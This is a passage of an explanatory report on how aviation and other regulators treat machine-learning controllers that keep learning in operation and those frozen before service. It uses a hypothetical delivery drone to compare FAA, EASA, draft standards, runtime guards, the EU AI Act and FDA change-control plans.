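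The comparison was also between a person and a computer, not between a fixed controller and a learning one. The results support using FALCON to help an operator of these boats handle the disturbances tested, but an ordinary autopilot might have achieved some of the same improvement. In the earlier boat trial with a halved thruster, a good fixed controller held the boat's heading as well as the adaptive one.

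Aurora planned another demonstration for summer 2026. It would provide stronger evidence for a safety argument if Sandia chose disturbances the developers had not seen and tested a fixed autopilot under the same conditions. Publishing the boat's largest departure from the safe zone in each run would also show whether it could have hit its neighbour before it finished adapting.

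## What regulators accept today

As of December 2026, a company that wants to put a learning component in an aircraft has a reasonably clear route to approval only if the component stops learning before it enters service. If the component keeps learning in flight, the company has to negotiate with a regulator that has no established method for judging it.

Suppose the owner of the delivery vehicle also builds a small delivery drone with eight rotors. Its controller learns the strength of each rotor in flight so it can compensate when a propeller chips. The developers want permission to leave the learning switched on.

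### The FAA's position

In the first version of its roadmap, from July 2024, the FAA calls learning systems a research topic and gives them a lower priority than learned systems, which don't change in operation. The developer of a learning system would have to build safety assurance into the operating environment or the learning process itself. The FAA thinks this may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. Such regulations would be a step towards the lifelong certification that researchers have proposed.

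The FAA expected work on learning systems to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years, until at least mid-2027. It thought regulators might need three to five years to agree on methods even for frozen systems in highly critical functions. It calls the roadmap a living document and scheduled its first position papers on particular uses of machine learning for early 2026. The drone's developers should therefore ask for the current policy before they settle on a design.

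The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for a frozen component. These require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and to reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level. The evidence for this is hard to produce for a neural network. Engineers normally derive detailed software requirements from the aircraft's requirements and check each step, but they cannot do so here because the network's weights come from data and do not correspond to individual requirements.

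The FAA therefore works out criteria with each applicant in a document called an issue paper, then records the final criteria as special conditions, which can guide later projects. The agency encourages companies to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm. Aviation engineers grade functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. For small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA says level D may be appropriate even for systems that could cause a loss of control, so the drone is a more realistic first project than an airliner. The developers could also test the learner on an experimental aircraft, though those flights would not by themselves qualify it for commercial service.

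### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024, excludes online learning and covers only models that developers have frozen by the time of approval. EASA also limits how critical the function can be. In aircraft, it will initially accept nothing above level C for models trained on examples labelled with the right answers (supervised learning), and nothing above level D for models trained on unlabelled data (unsupervised learning).

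In conventional aviation practice, engineers can sometimes meet such limits by assigning a component a lower level because an independent component backs it up. EASA does not allow this for parts that contain machine learning, though it plans to revisit the restriction as experience grows. For example, if a function is at level A, adding a guard will not bring its neural network down to level C.

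An unsupervised drone is outside the scope of Issue 02, even with a frozen controller. EASA sorts AI applications into three levels by how much authority they have, and Issue 02 covers only the first two. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it can act while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3 it has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not involved at all.

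On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for formal rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular parts of aviation, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving toward this. EASA intended Issue 02 as a basis for its formal rules, so developers should assume that online learning will remain excluded unless the final rules allow it.

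EASA released the newest document, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, on 3 June 2026 and opened it for comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 applications (EASA, 2026).

None of these additions permits a system to learn in operation. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, and Level 3 describes how much authority the model has. The drone's developers could use reinforcement learning to train a controller in a simulator, then freeze it and let it fly with nobody watching. The controller would operate at Level 3 but never learn in service. A cockpit display that kept adjusting its advice to each pilot would be learning online, even though it would only be Level 1.

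*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary by the blogger mefby, describes another proposal in Issue 03. EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall. According to the summary, the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. Those are the failures that a learning system on a damaged aircraft would be meant to prevent.

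The concept papers are not binding, but EASA said in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying the first two to certification projects through special conditions. Like the FAA, EASA can use such conditions to set terms for a single project before general rules exist.

### A joint standard still in draft

SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee is writing ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

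The first edition of SAE International and EUROCAE's ARP6983 / ED-324 will cover only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, up to level C for aircraft. The committee excluded online learning to limit risk, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft to the FAA. The Air Current, an aviation news service, also describes the first edition as limited to frozen models.

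The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". This works for a frozen model, because the version in the aircraft is the one engineers examined, but not for a controller that keeps adjusting itself in flight.

A later edition will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans a separate report on that subject for June 2027. Once the standard is published, a regulator may accept it as a way of complying with the rules. It would then help developers who freeze the drone's controller, but not those who want the controller to keep learning.

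### ASTM F3269 and the hope of avoiding recertification

ASTM F3269 applies to uncrewed aircraft that contain a "complex function", such as a neural network. It describes how to bound the aircraft's behaviour with a guard, so that the safety argument does not depend on verifying the network.

Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aviation software, engineers must show that a program meets its requirements and has no unintended functions. They look for unintended functions partly by checking which parts of the code their tests have run. This reveals very little about a neural network, because the same few lines of multiplication and addition may run for every input. One test can therefore run all the code without showing how the network will respond to the next input. Cofer argues that with a guard, the network may still behave unexpectedly, but this should not affect the aircraft's safety.

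Cofer lists four things a monitor can check. They differ in how well they would work if the complex function kept learning.

| What the monitor checks | Example on the drone | Effect of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Wind conditions in which the network is known to perform badly | The list of bad conditions goes out of date |
| The network's internal state | Patterns of activity linked to past errors | The patterns change, so the check may become useless |
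| Outputs | A rotor command above a fixed limit | None, because the limit does not depend on the network |
| State of the aircraft | The drone nearing the edge of its permitted area | None, as long as the guard's model of the drone is still right |

A developer who wants the function to change should therefore base the safety argument on the last two. The first two can still help the drone fly well, but engineers would have to recalibrate them after each change.

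Cofer said in 2020 that the standard's developers wanted the FAA to agree that a guard built to the standard was sufficient, so that a manufacturer could keep improving the complex function and its associated equipment and sensors without recertifying the aircraft. If the FAA agreed, the drone's developers could put the guard through conventional assurance once, which is possible because it does not learn, and then change the controller whenever they liked.

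The FAA had not agreed to this as of its 2024 roadmap. The roadmap listed runtime assurance as a research topic, with basic questions still open about the monitor and the backup, and discussed it only for learned systems. A guard can still support an application, but developers should not expect it to exempt later changes from review unless the terms of their approval say so. Changes to sensors need particular care, because if an update replaces a sensor that the guard relies on, the evidence supporting the guard no longer applies.

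### Changes approved in advance

A regulator can also approve a change before the manufacturer makes it. The manufacturer describes in a plan the changes it expects and the tests each must pass, and a change that follows the plan needs no new approval. This gives legal force to the kind of safety argument discussed earlier, which is about the procedure for accepting changes.

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the systems' future inputs. For example, if the delivery vehicle learns to brake early, it will make fewer hard stops and collect less data about them, so it may predict them less accurately.

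Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law, after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. A manufacturer might declare that the learned braking force can range from 50% to 100% of normal, and that learning can only lengthen the vehicle's following distance. It would not need to predict which brake will weaken or when. But this declaration would not cover a vehicle that began learning to steer against a swerve.

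These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

These articles also do not give the drone's developers a ready-made route to approval. The Act affects aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation safety law (EASA, 2026). EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to Section 2 of the Act's third chapter. That section includes Article 15 but not Article 43, so the developers cannot assume that the aviation rules will include Article 43's exemption for changes determined in advance.

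The most developed scheme of this kind is for medical devices in the United States. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to approve "predetermined change control plans", and the agency issued final guidance on plans for AI software two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

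Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans, and its plan allows retraining for a new model of scanner. The manufacturer can install the new version without a new application if it finds at least 190 of the bleeds (95%) in 200 stored scans that each contain one. A result of 190 shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 92%, so a good plan would allow for this margin when setting the pass mark.

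The agency's guidance also allows changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between devices, provided the plan describes them. In principle, this comes close to approving a system that learns in operation. But the manufacturer of a scan-reading program has time to test changes on stored scans with known answers, while a drone that chips a propeller in flight lacks both the time and the test data. A similar plan for aircraft would therefore suit retraining between flights.

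### Four designs for the drone

The developers' choice of route depends on how much of the controller they are willing to fix in advance.

| Design | Route in December 2026 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among frozen controllers, each prepared for a listed rotor fault | Criteria agreed with the regulator for this project | No controller exists for an unlisted fault |
| Use a frozen network that estimates rotor strength from recent measurements | The same, if the regulator accepts that the network is frozen | Tests must cover many sequences of measurements |
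| Retrain on the ground between flights | New safety assurance for each version | No help during the flight in which the fault occurs |
| Change the network's weights in flight, behind a guard | Experimental flights, or an attempt to negotiate special conditions | No established method for showing that it is safe |

Some systems, such as the second design, are hard to classify as either learned or learning. The network's weights never change, but it keeps a running estimate of each rotor's strength, so its commands depend on what has happened during the flight. Engineers can examine the exact program that will fly, which they cannot do with the fourth design, but they still have to show that a misleading series of measurements will not produce a dangerous estimate. The developers should ask the regulator early how it would classify such a network.

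The second design is probably the best choice for a small drone. It can compensate within seconds for a fault of unknown size, and the developers can test one fixed program against thousands of simulated faults. It will probably do worse with kinds of fault it was not trained on, but the fourth design is not guaranteed to handle those well either.

### Does freezing a system keep it safe?

Regulators have good reasons to start with frozen systems. The FAA holds the designer responsible for how a system behaves, and it distinguishes learned from learning AI by whether the algorithm is under the designer's direct control. A designer can answer for a version that engineers have tested, but if the system has since changed in flight, the designer can answer only for the learning rule and the guard. Proofs about those depend on assumptions that an unforeseen event may break.

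Frozen systems also make it easier to learn from accidents. If 1,000 drones run the same controller and one crashes because of a fault in it, investigators can reproduce the fault and the manufacturer can correct all 1,000. If each drone has learned separately, investigators have to recover the version that crashed and then find out how many of the other 999 have the same problem. Recording every change would help if the recorder survived the crash.

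Regulators also have little experience with machine learning in critical functions. EASA does not yet accept even frozen networks at levels A and B, so it would make little sense to introduce networks that change in operation at those levels first.

A frozen system can still become less reliable as the world around it changes. Suppose a frozen network helps aircraft find the runway, and misses it on one approach in 1,000 at airports with an old type of lights and one in 50 at airports with a new type. When 10% of approaches are to airports with the new lights, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029, nearly three times the rate with only the old lights. When half are, it is 0.0105, more than ten times that rate, even though the software has not changed and its certificate is still valid.

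The FAA accepts that a change in operating conditions may affect a learned system's performance. It would deal with this through the same in-service safety monitoring programme it uses for conventional systems. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how, after deployment, they will detect and manage "data drift", a gradual change in the data a system receives.

However, the runway example supports monitoring and prompt updates more than learning in flight. Airports replace their lights over months or years. As soon as the network's performance falls, the operator can stop using it at airports with the new lights while the developers retrain it and test the new version. The FAA notes that the need to assure each update limits how often developers can issue one, and it wants sufficient but proportionate methods for assuring revisions. If checking an update takes six months, a faster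 way to check small changes could prevent more harm than learning in flight would.

The reply is much stronger when the change is sudden and the aircraft has no safe fallback. If a drone's propeller breaks over a street, an update cannot arrive in time, and if the frozen controller cannot keep the drone in the air, even an unproven learner may be worth trying. A regulator could let the learner act only after the approved controller and its backup have both failed. The learner could then do little harm in normal flight, provided it cannot switch itself on. Developers would still have to show that the drone can detect such a failure reliably and early enough for the learner to help.
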